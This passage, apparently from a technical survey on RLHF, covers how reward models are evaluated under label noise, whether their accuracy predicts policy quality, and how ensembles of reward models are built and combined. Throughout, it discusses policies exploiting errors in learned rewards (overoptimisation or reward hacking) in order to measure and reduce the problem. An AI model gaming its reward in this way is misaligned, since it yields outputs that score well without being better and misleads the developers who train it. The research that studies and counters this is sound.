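$$a_{\text{obs}} = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + a(1-2\varepsilon)$$

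If 25% of the labels are wrong, a reward model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.675 + 0.025, or 70%. A perfect one scores 75%. Solving for the true accuracy gives

$$a = \frac{a_{\text{obs}} - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The estimate of true accuracy depends heavily on ε. An observed accuracy of 70% means a true accuracy of 75% if 10% of labels are wrong, 80% if 17% are wrong, and 90% if 25% are wrong. Mistaking the 28% disagreement between Stiennon and colleagues' labelers for an error rate would give an estimate of 95%.

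The number of held-out labels also limits precision. With N comparisons, the standard error of the observed accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a_{\text{obs}}(1-a_{\text{obs}})}{N}}$$

An accuracy of 70% measured on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 67% to 73%. Correcting for 25% label noise doubles the standard error, and the interval for the true accuracy runs from about 84% to 96%. Comparing two reward models on the same labels is more precise than using separate test sets, because only the pairs they rank differently affect the gap in accuracy. If they differ on 100 of the 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the gap is about 1 point, compared with about 2 points if each model had its own test set of 1,000 pairs.

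Public benchmarks seem to show such a ceiling. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE), for which 6,120 visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compared pairs of anonymous answers. The best evaluator, a combination of several large language models, matched 68.6% of the votes. More than a year later, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models as judges, and their accuracy on PPE votes ranged only from 60% to 70%. The same models scored between 83% and 93% on pairs from RewardBench 2, whose builders checked which answers were correct.

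Random labelling mistakes may not be the only reason a model disagrees with held-out labels. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% on RewardBench 2 but only 62.7% on PPE, where several weaker models scored higher. Perhaps it applies a different standard from the people whose votes supplied PPE's labels.

### When label errors are not independent

The formula overstates true accuracy if people and the reward model tend to make errors on the same comparisons. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with 2% of labels wrong and the reward model right 98% of the time. The other half are hard, with 48% of labels wrong and the reward model right 82% of the time. Overall, 25% of labels are again wrong and the reward model is again right 90% of the time, but the observed accuracy is 73.7% instead of 70%. The formula would then give a true accuracy of 97% instead of 90%.

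Shared biases can do more damage, because predictions that reproduce them count as correct on held-out labels. In the extreme case, a reward model that reproduced every labelling error would score 100% on held-out labels, although its true accuracy was only 75%. A score above the estimated ceiling therefore means that either the estimate of ε is too high or the reward model has learned some of the labellers' errors.

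### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

Answering this is expensive because it requires training models or selecting responses with many reward models and measuring each result. Gao and colleagues measured quality with a gold reward model, as did *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Frick and colleagues collected human votes, and Malik and colleagues used automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and coding.

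| Study | Reward models | How they were used | Relation to policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Various sizes and amounts of data | Best-of-1,000 | "Weak evidence" that equal validation loss means equal robustness |
| Wen and colleagues | Ten, with different shares of training labels flipped | Best-of-n and PPO | Spearman correlation with accuracy: 0.75 and 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | Nine public models | DPO | Pearson correlation with accuracy: 0.77 |
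| Razin and colleagues | Five trained on different responses, one artificial | One epoch of RLOO, a policy gradient method | Pearson correlation with accuracy: −0.28 on the policy's own responses, −0.51 on other responses |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-n, 17 for PPO | Best-of-16 and PPO | Pearson correlation with accuracy: 0.87 for best-of-16; PPO results level off |

Large differences in held-out performance seem to be informative, but small ones may not be. Coste and colleagues trained several 44-million-parameter reward models on labels without noise and found minor differences in validation loss. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

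Wen and colleagues made efficient use of their ten reward models by treating each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and measured what share of the possible improvement each policy achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here J is the average gold score, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained on the imperfect reward, and π* is the policy trained the same way on the gold reward. The PPO runs used no KL penalty. The design probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is in practice, because the reward models differed only in how many training labels were flipped, whereas public reward models also differ in their starting network and in the kinds of responses they trained on.

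Even so, reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. This should not happen with the independent, normally distributed noise that Gao and colleagues considered, because accuracy alone then determines what fraction of the rise in the reward is real. Wen and colleagues calculated the relation numerically, but it also has a simple formula:

$$\text{real fraction} = \cos^2(\pi a)$$

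In this formula π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. The fraction is 10% at an accuracy of 60%, 35% at 70%, and 90% at 90%. Some of the actual best-of-n results were outliers from this curve. With one reward model as the gold standard, gold scores hardly fell with further optimisation, but with another they fell for nearly every proxy. The errors must therefore have had some structure that accuracy does not measure.

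Only Frick and colleagues' result in the table is based on human judgements of the final policies. Each of their nine reward models ranked 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and they used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each reward model's preferences. People then compared the trained models and some baselines in 12,190 blind votes. The reward models' accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best, better than their accuracy on questions with checkable answers. Their scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

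Neither figure is precise. With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also chose models that did well on RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores can hide or reverse a correlation that holds across a wider range. A policy trained with DPO on a fixed set of responses has less opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors than one trained with PPO.

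Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy was closely related to performance with best-of-16 but not with PPO. PPO performance also fell significantly when the reward model and PPO used different sets of prompts, and fell most when the reward model started from a different network than the policy. For example, Llama Instruct reward models did poorly with a Tulu policy, even though the 8-billion-parameter versions of both descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

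*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that language models performed best when trained with moderately accurate reward models. The mathematics of policy training may explain why.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy training also depends on the gaps between them. Take a policy that gives one of two responses to a prompt, choosing the better one with probability p. If the reward model scores the better response higher by Δ, the average reward rises with the log odds of choosing it at a rate of

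$$p(1-p)\Delta$$

Two reward models with margins of 2 and 0.02 both rank the responses correctly. When the policy chooses each response with probability ½, the first gives a gradient of 0.5 and the second a gradient of 0.005, so the policy initially learns a hundred times more slowly with the second.

Rescaling all the rewards would fix this example, but not the general problem. A reward model may score sensible answers far above gibberish but score the better of two sensible answers only slightly above the other. If the policy never writes gibberish, it gains nothing from the large margins, but they still keep the small ones small after rescaling.

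Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the bound tenfold. It applies to the gold reward as well as to the reward used in training. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model in the proof scores a very good response much higher than everything else and gets most other comparisons wrong.

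To test the theory, they trained five reward models, varying the share of training comparisons in which both responses came from the policy itself, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The other comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from other models. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between gold scores without changing their order. The table shows some of these models, with all rewards on a common scale.

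| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores with reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in the gold score was 0.83. Averaging variance and accuracy gave a higher correlation, 0.94. The perfectly accurate model with reduced gaps between rewards raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself.

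The negative correlations with accuracy do not mean that accuracy is harmful, because they come from six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They acknowledge that the relation depends on which models are included. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With the learned reward models, the gold score levelled off sooner and could fall, and more accurate models generally reached a given gold score with a smaller KL divergence.

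In another experiment with four public reward models and several policies, the best reward model depended on the policy. One reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, so the gold score did not rise to match. A developer can measure reward variance without new labels by scoring several responses to each prompt, but random scores would also have high variance.

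Best-of-n does not have this problem, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This helps explain why both Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results.

### Which errors matter

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that some errors barely affect policy training and others speed it up. In the simplest case it studies, a response's log probability, before normalisation, changes at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage. The advantage is the response's reward minus the policy's average reward. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes therefore has little effect. Scoring a below-average response even lower than it deserves usually does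 little harm either.

A reward model's error can help training when the policy writes mediocre responses far more often than excellent ones. Suppose the policy writes an excellent response (reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.5) 30% of the time, and a bad one (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.16. The upward push on a response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.01 × 0.84, or about 0.008, for the excellent response and 0.30 × 0.34, or about 0.10, for the mediocre one, so training mainly makes the mediocre response more likely. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the average falls to 0.01. The excellent response still gets a push of about 0.01, while the mediocre one becomes slightly less likely.

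Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design versions of accuracy that weight errors by how much they harm training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the quality of the final policy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Lai and colleagues studied the reasons behind correct choices in generative reward models, which write an explanation before choosing a response. Two of these models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B as the reward model. When RRM-32B was used, the policy's performance collapsed while its reward kept rising.

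RRM-32B reached the right choice for a poor reason more often than Qwen3-14B did, for example by preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an explanation that did not match the reference reasoning, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A policy can exploit a preference for bullet points even if that preference happened to give the right answers in the test. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two reward models may differ in other ways, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasoning and judged whether explanations matched it. An explanation may also not reflect what determined the choice.

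### Designing a better validation set

Developers should split the data by prompt instead of by comparison. When labelers rank several responses to the same prompt, a random split of the comparisons would put most responses from the test set into the training set too. The order of some test pairs would even follow from training pairs, because A should beat C if A beats B and B beats C. The test prompts should still resemble those used for policy training. When Wen and colleagues replaced or reworded more of the test prompts, accuracy became a worse predictor of PPO results.

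Splitting by annotator tests whether a reward model has learned the personal habits of the people who labelled its training data. If it predicts their labels better than those of new people, it probably has learned some. For a fair comparison, both groups should judge the same pairs. The split can't reveal a bias that everyone shares.

A developer can estimate the noise ceiling by collecting repeated labels and calculating ε from how often they agree. With two labels on each of 500 pairs and 25% of labels wrong, the standard error of ε would be about 2 points, which adds roughly 3.5 points of uncertainty to the true accuracy in the earlier example. Uncertainty in ε does not affect which of two reward models looks better on the same test set.

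Repeating every label is less efficient than labelling more pairs once. Suppose the budget covers 3,000 labels, the label error rate ε is known to be 25%, and the model's true accuracy is 90%. Taking the majority of three labels on 1,000 pairs raises the ceiling on measured accuracy from 75% to 84%, but estimates the true accuracy with a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 1.7 points for single labels on 3,000 pairs. A sensible compromise is to repeat a few hundred labels to estimate the noise and spend the rest of the budget on new pairs.

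The choice of test responses matters too. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was most informative for PPO when the test compared highly ranked responses with middling ones, but for best-of-n it worked better to compare middling responses with poor ones. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's results on its weaker categories of prompt predicted policy quality slightly better than its average result did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area.

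The two studies that tested reward models on the policy's own responses seem to disagree. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Testing on these responses gave the highest correlation for PPO (0.65, against 0.61 for the original test set) but not for best-of-n (0.64, against 0.75). In Razin and colleagues' experiment, reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but poorly on the policy's responses were poor at training the policy. The results probably differ because Wen and colleagues' random flips damaged their reward models on all kinds of responses, so the damage was detectable with any test set. Razin and colleagues' reward models differed in the kinds of responses they had trained on, so testing them on the policy's responses was the only way to tell which had learned enough about the policy.

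Both studies took these responses from the policy before training, so neither tested the responses it wrote later. Developers need fresh labels during training to test those. With 200 new labels, a fall in observed accuracy from 70% to 60% would be about 2.7 standard errors, enough to justify a closer look. Some of the fall could be harmless, though, because the policy's responses become more alike and people agree less about which is better. Comparing the current policy's responses with the starting policy's partly avoids this problem. If the reward model predicts that the current policy's response is better in 90% of pairs but people prefer it in only 55%, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the reward.

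Once developers train on those fresh labels, they need new ones for the next test. Using one validation set repeatedly makes results look too good, even if developers never train on it. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 20 equally good reward models using 1,000 labels, the chosen model's score could be inflated by up to about 2.7 points on average. Public benchmarks carry a similar risk. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for their own, possibly because some developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

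## How is an ensemble of reward models built and combined?

Two reward models with the same accuracy on held-out labels can still give different scores to responses unlike those in the training data. Developers combine several models in an ensemble, hoping that when one scores a response too highly, the others will not. How well this works depends on how much the models' errors differ and on the rule used to combine their scores.

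### Why diversity matters more than number

Suppose each member's score equals the true reward plus an error with variance s², and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of K members is a sum of K² terms, one for each ordered pair of members, divided by K². The K terms that pair a member with itself equal s², and the other K(K − 1) equal ρs². This gives

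$$\text{Var}(\text{average error}) = s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

The table shows the error variance that remains, as a share of a single member's.

| Members | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Two members with a correlation of 0.2 do better than any number of members with a correlation of 0.8. Each extra member also helps less than the one before. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable difference in results between three and four members, but usually little between four and five.

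An error that every member makes has a correlation of 1 across members, so averaging does not reduce it. If all five members score long answers 2 points too high, their average is also 2 points too high.

Noisy labels are one source of shared error. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) splits a network's error into a part that comes from randomness in training and a part that comes from noise in the data. If all members train on the same data, they share the part due to noise, so averaging can reduce the error from training randomness but not the error from mistaken labels. In this model, ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from the data.

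### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

Changing the random seed for fine-tuning takes less compute than any other way of making members differ. In Coste and colleagues' ensembles, the seed determined the order of the training data and the initial weights of the layer that outputs the score. Everything else was identical, including the pretrained network.

Another way, which takes more compute, is to pretrain a separate language model for each member. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

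These reward models had nearly the same held-out accuracy. At the largest size, it averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more when choosing the best of several new responses. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models chose the same response.

| Responses per prompt | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining | Chance |
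|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 75% | 67% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% | 6% |
| 32 | 50% | 32% | 47% | 35% | 3% |

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because two of 32 responses may be almost equally good, so the scores are more informative. With 64 summaries per prompt, a reward model scored its top-ranked summary 2.21 points above an average one. Reward models with the same pretraining scored that summary 1.96 points above average, and those with different pretraining scored it 1.68 points above. Rescoring with models that shared the same pretraining therefore revealed only about half as much overrating as rescoring with models that didn't (0.25 points against 0.53).

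If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these figures imply a correlation of 0.89 between scores from reward models with the same pretraining and 0.76 between scores from those with different pretraining. These correlations are not values of ρ, because they include what both reward models get right, and separating out the errors would require knowing the true reward. Still, members that differ only in their fine-tuning seed are more alike than members pretrained separately, and few developers can afford to pretrain five language models to avoid this. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, though these are small by current standards.

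### Should every member see all the labels?

Christiano and colleagues also varied the data by training each of their three members on a bootstrap sample, which contains only about 63% of the distinct comparisons. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) instead trained every network on the whole dataset. They reasoned that deep networks usually do better with more data, and that random starting weights and data order already make the members differ. Coste and colleagues also used the whole dataset, because reward models trained on less data had a higher validation loss and performed worse. A bootstrap sample would have contained only about 29,000 of their 46,000 comparisons.

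Bootstrapping lowers the correlation between members partly by making each member worse. Suppose label noise contributes 0.8 to a reward model's error variance and randomness in training contributes 0.2. Five members trained on all the labels share the error from label noise, so their average has an error variance of 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84. Resampling the labels typically adds about as much variance again as the label noise did, and this extra 0.8 is independent across members. The correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.44, but the error variance of the average rises to 0.8 + 1.0/5 = 1.0, the same as for one reward model trained on all the labels. With three members, as in 2017, it would be 1.13.

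The calculation assumes that the reward model changes smoothly as its labels change. Averaging over bootstrap samples can help more when a few labels drastically change the fitted model. The calculation is still consistent with the warning in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) that a bootstrapped ensemble may do worse than a single network trained on all the data.

Bootstrapping looks better for measuring uncertainty. In the same example, the scores of bootstrapped members vary around their average with a variance of 1.0, which matches the real error variance of a reward model trained on all the labels. Members that share all their labels have a variance of only 0.2, which greatly understates that error. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) shows mathematically that, for linear models, a bootstrapped ensemble with suitable settings can reproduce the correct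 Bayesian uncertainty exactly, whereas an ensemble without bootstrapping generally cannot, apart from some special cases.

How much this matters depends on whether training randomness or data sampling contributes more error. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that training randomness contributed more to uncertainty, so using different seeds captured most of it. That may not hold for fine-tuned reward models, because they start from the same pretrained weights, which reduces training randomness, and their labels are unusually noisy.

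Training every member on all the labels is the better default when the aim is a more accurate average. The 2017 system had reason to bootstrap because it also needed held-out labels for each member and disagreement between members to choose queries.

### Holding each member near its own random start

L2 regularisation creates a problem for ensembles. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as a dilemma: without a penalty the members overfit, but an ordinary L2 penalty pulls them all towards zero and makes them too similar where there is little data. The proposed solution is to pull each member towards its own random starting point, or anchor. For member k, the loss becomes

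$$L_k = \sum_i L_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j \left(w_{k,j} - a_{k,j}\right)^2$$

where the w's are the member's weights and the a's are its anchors.

The table shows this effect in the earlier one-feature example, using two members with anchors of +1 and −1 and λ = 1. It gives the fitted weight on the feature after different numbers of comparisons that all favour it.

| Agreeing comparisons | Ordinary L2, either member | Anchor at +1 | Anchor at −1 |
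|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 2.10 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 3.62 | 3.14 |

With ordinary L2, the two members agree perfectly even about a feature that no label has tested. Anchors make them disagree completely about that feature, and the gap narrows from 2.0 to 0.9 and then 0.5 as evidence accumulates, which is how a measure of uncertainty should behave. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) proves that suitable anchors make the members exact samples from the Bayesian posterior if the prior and the likelihood are both normal in the weights.

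Neural networks don't satisfy that assumption, so the penalty strength λ needs tuning. *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (2020) reports that anchored ensembles performed poorly until the researchers lowered λ from its original value of 1 to 0.4 for two image datasets and 0.1 for a third. Anchors add diversity only where the members' starting weights differ. If five members start from the same pretrained network, a penalty on the distance from its weights pulls them together. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, therefore applies anchors to parts that begin with random weights, such as small scoring networks on top of a shared language model.

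### Putting the scores on a common scale

Ensemble members can agree perfectly on every comparison and still give very different scores. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the margins between scores, so adding any constant C(x) to all of a reward model's scores for prompt x leaves the loss unchanged. These constants may differ between members and from prompt to prompt.

Suppose three members score two responses to the same prompt on a common scale, giving response A 2, 2 and 2, and response B 3, 0 and 0. The lowest score is 2 for A and 0 for B, so a rule that uses the minimum prefers A. Adding constants of 0, 10 and 20 to the three members' scores changes A's scores to 2, 12 and 22, and B's to 3, 10 and 20. The minimum is now 2 for A and 3 for B, so the rule prefers B. It now uses only the member with the smallest constant, which happens to prefer B. The median has the same weakness,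 because it uses only the member whose constant is in the middle.

A still has the higher mean, 12 to 11, because the constants add the same amount to both averages. But they can badly distort the standard deviation. *RewardUQ* warns that developers often forget to correct for the constants, which can make members appear to disagree widely when only their constants differ.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training with a centring penalty:

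$$L_{\text{centred}} = L_{\text{Bradley-Terry}} + \eta\,\big(r(x, y^{+}) + r(x, y^{-})\big)^2$$

averaged over the training pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and η is 0.01. If the two scores are c + m/2 and c − m/2, the penalty is 4ηc². It pulls the midpoint c towards zero and doesn't affect the margin m. Even a small η is enough, because nothing in the Bradley-Terry loss resists it. The paper prints this term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would push the midpoint away from zero. *RewardUQ* writes it as part of a loss, which must be what Eisenstein and colleagues intended.

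The centring penalty applies to each pair separately, so high scores on one prompt can't offset low scores on another, as they can with the batch penalty of Hong and colleagues. With best-of-n, a developer could also remove the constants after training by subtracting each member's average score over the n responses to a prompt.

A simpler fix was enough for the 2017 system because its clips all came from one task. Each member had a single free constant, and normalising its rewards to a mean of zero removed that constant. Normalising also equalised the spread of the members' scores, which the centring penalty doesn't do. Under the penalty, a member whose margins are twice as large as the others' still has twice the influence on the mean.

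### Rules for combining the scores

Coste and colleagues tested three rules: the mean, the minimum (which they call worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation). Eisenstein and colleagues tested the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. For K members with scores r₁ to r_K, the mean and variance are

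$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2$$

Suppose five ensemble members score response A at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and response B at 6.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The table uses a variance weight of 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues with best-of-n sampling.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.40 | B |
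| Median | 2.00 | 1.50 | A |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 1.50 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | 0.78 | A |
| Mean − standard deviation | 1.94 | 0.60 | A |

The mean favours B because one member gives it a very high score. If that score reflects a real quality that the other members fail to detect, the mean makes the right choice. If the score is an error, a policy trained on the mean can exploit it, although averaging reduces the error to a fifth of its size. The minimum overrates a response only if every member overrates it.

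The median protects against a single outlier in either direction. Suppose four members score a response at 3.0 and one scores it at −1.0. The median is 3.0, so the response would beat A, as it would on the mean (2.2). It would lose to A under the minimum and the two rules that subtract a measure of spread. The median is therefore a sensible choice for guarding against a faulty member, but it doesn't generally penalise disagreement.

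Subtracting the spread can lower a response's reward when one member scores it higher. If all five members had scored B at 1.5, both of these rules would have given it 1.5. Raising one member's score to 6.0 lowers the result to 0.78 under one rule and 0.60 under the other, both below every member's score.

The right weight on the variance also depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, the mean and the standard deviation double but the variance quadruples. B's result then falls from 0.78 to −1.68. A weight tuned for one ensemble may therefore be far too high or low for another whose scores have a different spread.

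### A justification for subtracting the variance

Developers first adopted these rules because they seemed reasonable and worked in tests. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of them from one principle. They treat the reward for a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p, and imagine an opponent who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q. The opponent wants the average reward to be low but pays for moving away from p, at a price of β per unit of KL divergence:

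$$\tilde r = \min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\} = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The result is the reward that the policy should train on. When β is very large, the opponent can't afford to change anything, and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, the opponent can put all the probability on the worst case, and the formula gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly

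$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is Coste and colleagues' variance rule with a weight of 1/(2β), so their weight of 0.5 corresponds to β = 1.

For response B above, p is far from normal, and with β = 1 the exact formula gives 1.72 while the variance rule gives 0.78. The exact result is never below the lowest member's score. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the variance rule's result can be, and that it is then too pessimistic. They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and the shape of p is hard to estimate from a few members. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five members and normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of the variance estimate is √(2/4), or 71%. Reducing this to 20% would take 51 members.

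Hahami and colleagues also propose setting β equal to the strength of the KL penalty, so that developers have one less value to tune. This part of the argument is weaker, because at the penalty of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the weight on the variance would be 10 and B's result would be about −30, while the exact formula gives 1.51. In some of their PPO runs, Coste and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 with a KL penalty of 0.01, but the proposal would set that weight to 50. Hahami and colleagues note that the two uses of β have different roles and need not match. Their derivation gives a reason to subtract a multiple of the variance, but developers still have to find the right multiple by experiment.

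Pessimism is also a choice. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment without an opponent gives the same formula with the sign reversed, μ + σ²/(2β), which rewards uncertainty. Pessimism makes sense because a policy trained to maximise the score tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. It also needs σ² to reflect the real uncertainty, because if all members make the same mistake, σ² is zero and the rule subtracts nothing.

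### Giving confident members more weight

The rules so far treat all members equally. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, instead give more weight to members that appear confident, in order to cope with labels from many inconsistent annotators. In their reward models, an encoder first turns each moment of behaviour into a normal distribution over a set of hidden values, and a decoder turns a sample from that distribution into a reward. A penalty during training pulls the distribution towards a fixed standard normal. A member that has learned nothing about an input would simply output the standard normal, so Xue and colleagues use the KL divergence from it, D, as a measure of confidence. Member k's weight is

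$$G_k = \frac{e^{D_k}}{\sum_j e^{D_j}}$$

and the combined reward is the weighted average. If three members have divergences of 0.5, 1 and 3, their weights are 7%, 11% and 82%. The exponential can therefore reduce an ensemble to little more than one member.

Xue and colleagues tested the method with PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks. For each task, they simulated 100 annotators who differed in how random and short-sighted their choices were, how readily they declared ties, and how often they made mistakes (up to 20% of the time). The full method clearly improved on ordinary PEBBLE in all six tasks. They compared the confidence weights with plain averaging on only one task, a two-legged walker, with five runs. Training fluctuated severely with plain averaging and was more stable with the confidence weights.

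Much of the overall gain probably came from the penalty on the hidden values. On a half-cheetah task, raising the penalty's strength from 1 to 100 increased the agent's score from around 200 to nearly 600. The simulated annotators all judged by the same true reward, so they differed only in their errors and habits. The method has no information about who supplied each label, and its weights depend only on the behaviour being scored.

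A member can also be confident and wrong. Suppose the member that scored response B at 6.0 has a divergence one unit higher than the other four. Its weight rises from 20% to 40%, and B's combined score rises from 2.4 to 3.3. If the 6.0 is a mistake, confidence weighting makes it easier for a policy to exploit, whereas taking the minimum would have excluded it.

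## Do ensembles stop a policy from exploiting reward errors?

In two studies from 2023, an ensemble usually beat a single reward model, but their conclusions differ on how much exploitation remains. Coste and colleagues report that cautious rules for combining the members' scores practically eliminate overoptimisation under best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it.

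### Random flips and a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. The policy, a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters, wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, which Dubois and colleagues had fitted to human preferences, picked the better response in each pair and also graded the final results. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models at three sizes (7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters), with either 0% or 25% of the labels flipped.

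They then optimised heavily, running best-of-n up to n = 12,500, which took about 700 hours of computing on A100 chips for 1,000 prompts. With the 44-million-parameter models, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% above the average for single reward models with clean labels, and about 75% above it with noisy labels (up to 70% in the abstract). The gold score never fell when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum, or the mean minus half the variance. With the plain mean and noisy labels, it rose and then fell.

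The percentages depend on where the gold score's zero lies. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% gain, but if every score were 1 higher, the same rise would be a 21% gain. Win rates avoid this problem, so the table shows how often an ensemble's response had a higher gold score than a single reward model's when 25% of labels were flipped.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance rule | PPO, variance rule |
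|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 63.1% |

With clean labels and the 44-million-parameter models, the variance rule won 57.2% of best-of-n comparisons, a percentage point less than with noisy labels. Noise therefore made the ensemble's percentage advantage look much larger but hardly changed how often its response was better. The advantage also didn't shrink as the reward models grew. Under best-of-n it was largest at 1.3 billion parameters, although that is still a small model.

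PPO was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. A response that has become ten times as likely loses 0.02 points of reward at a coefficient of 0.01 and 0.46 points at 0.2. The larger loss is enough to discourage many real improvements.

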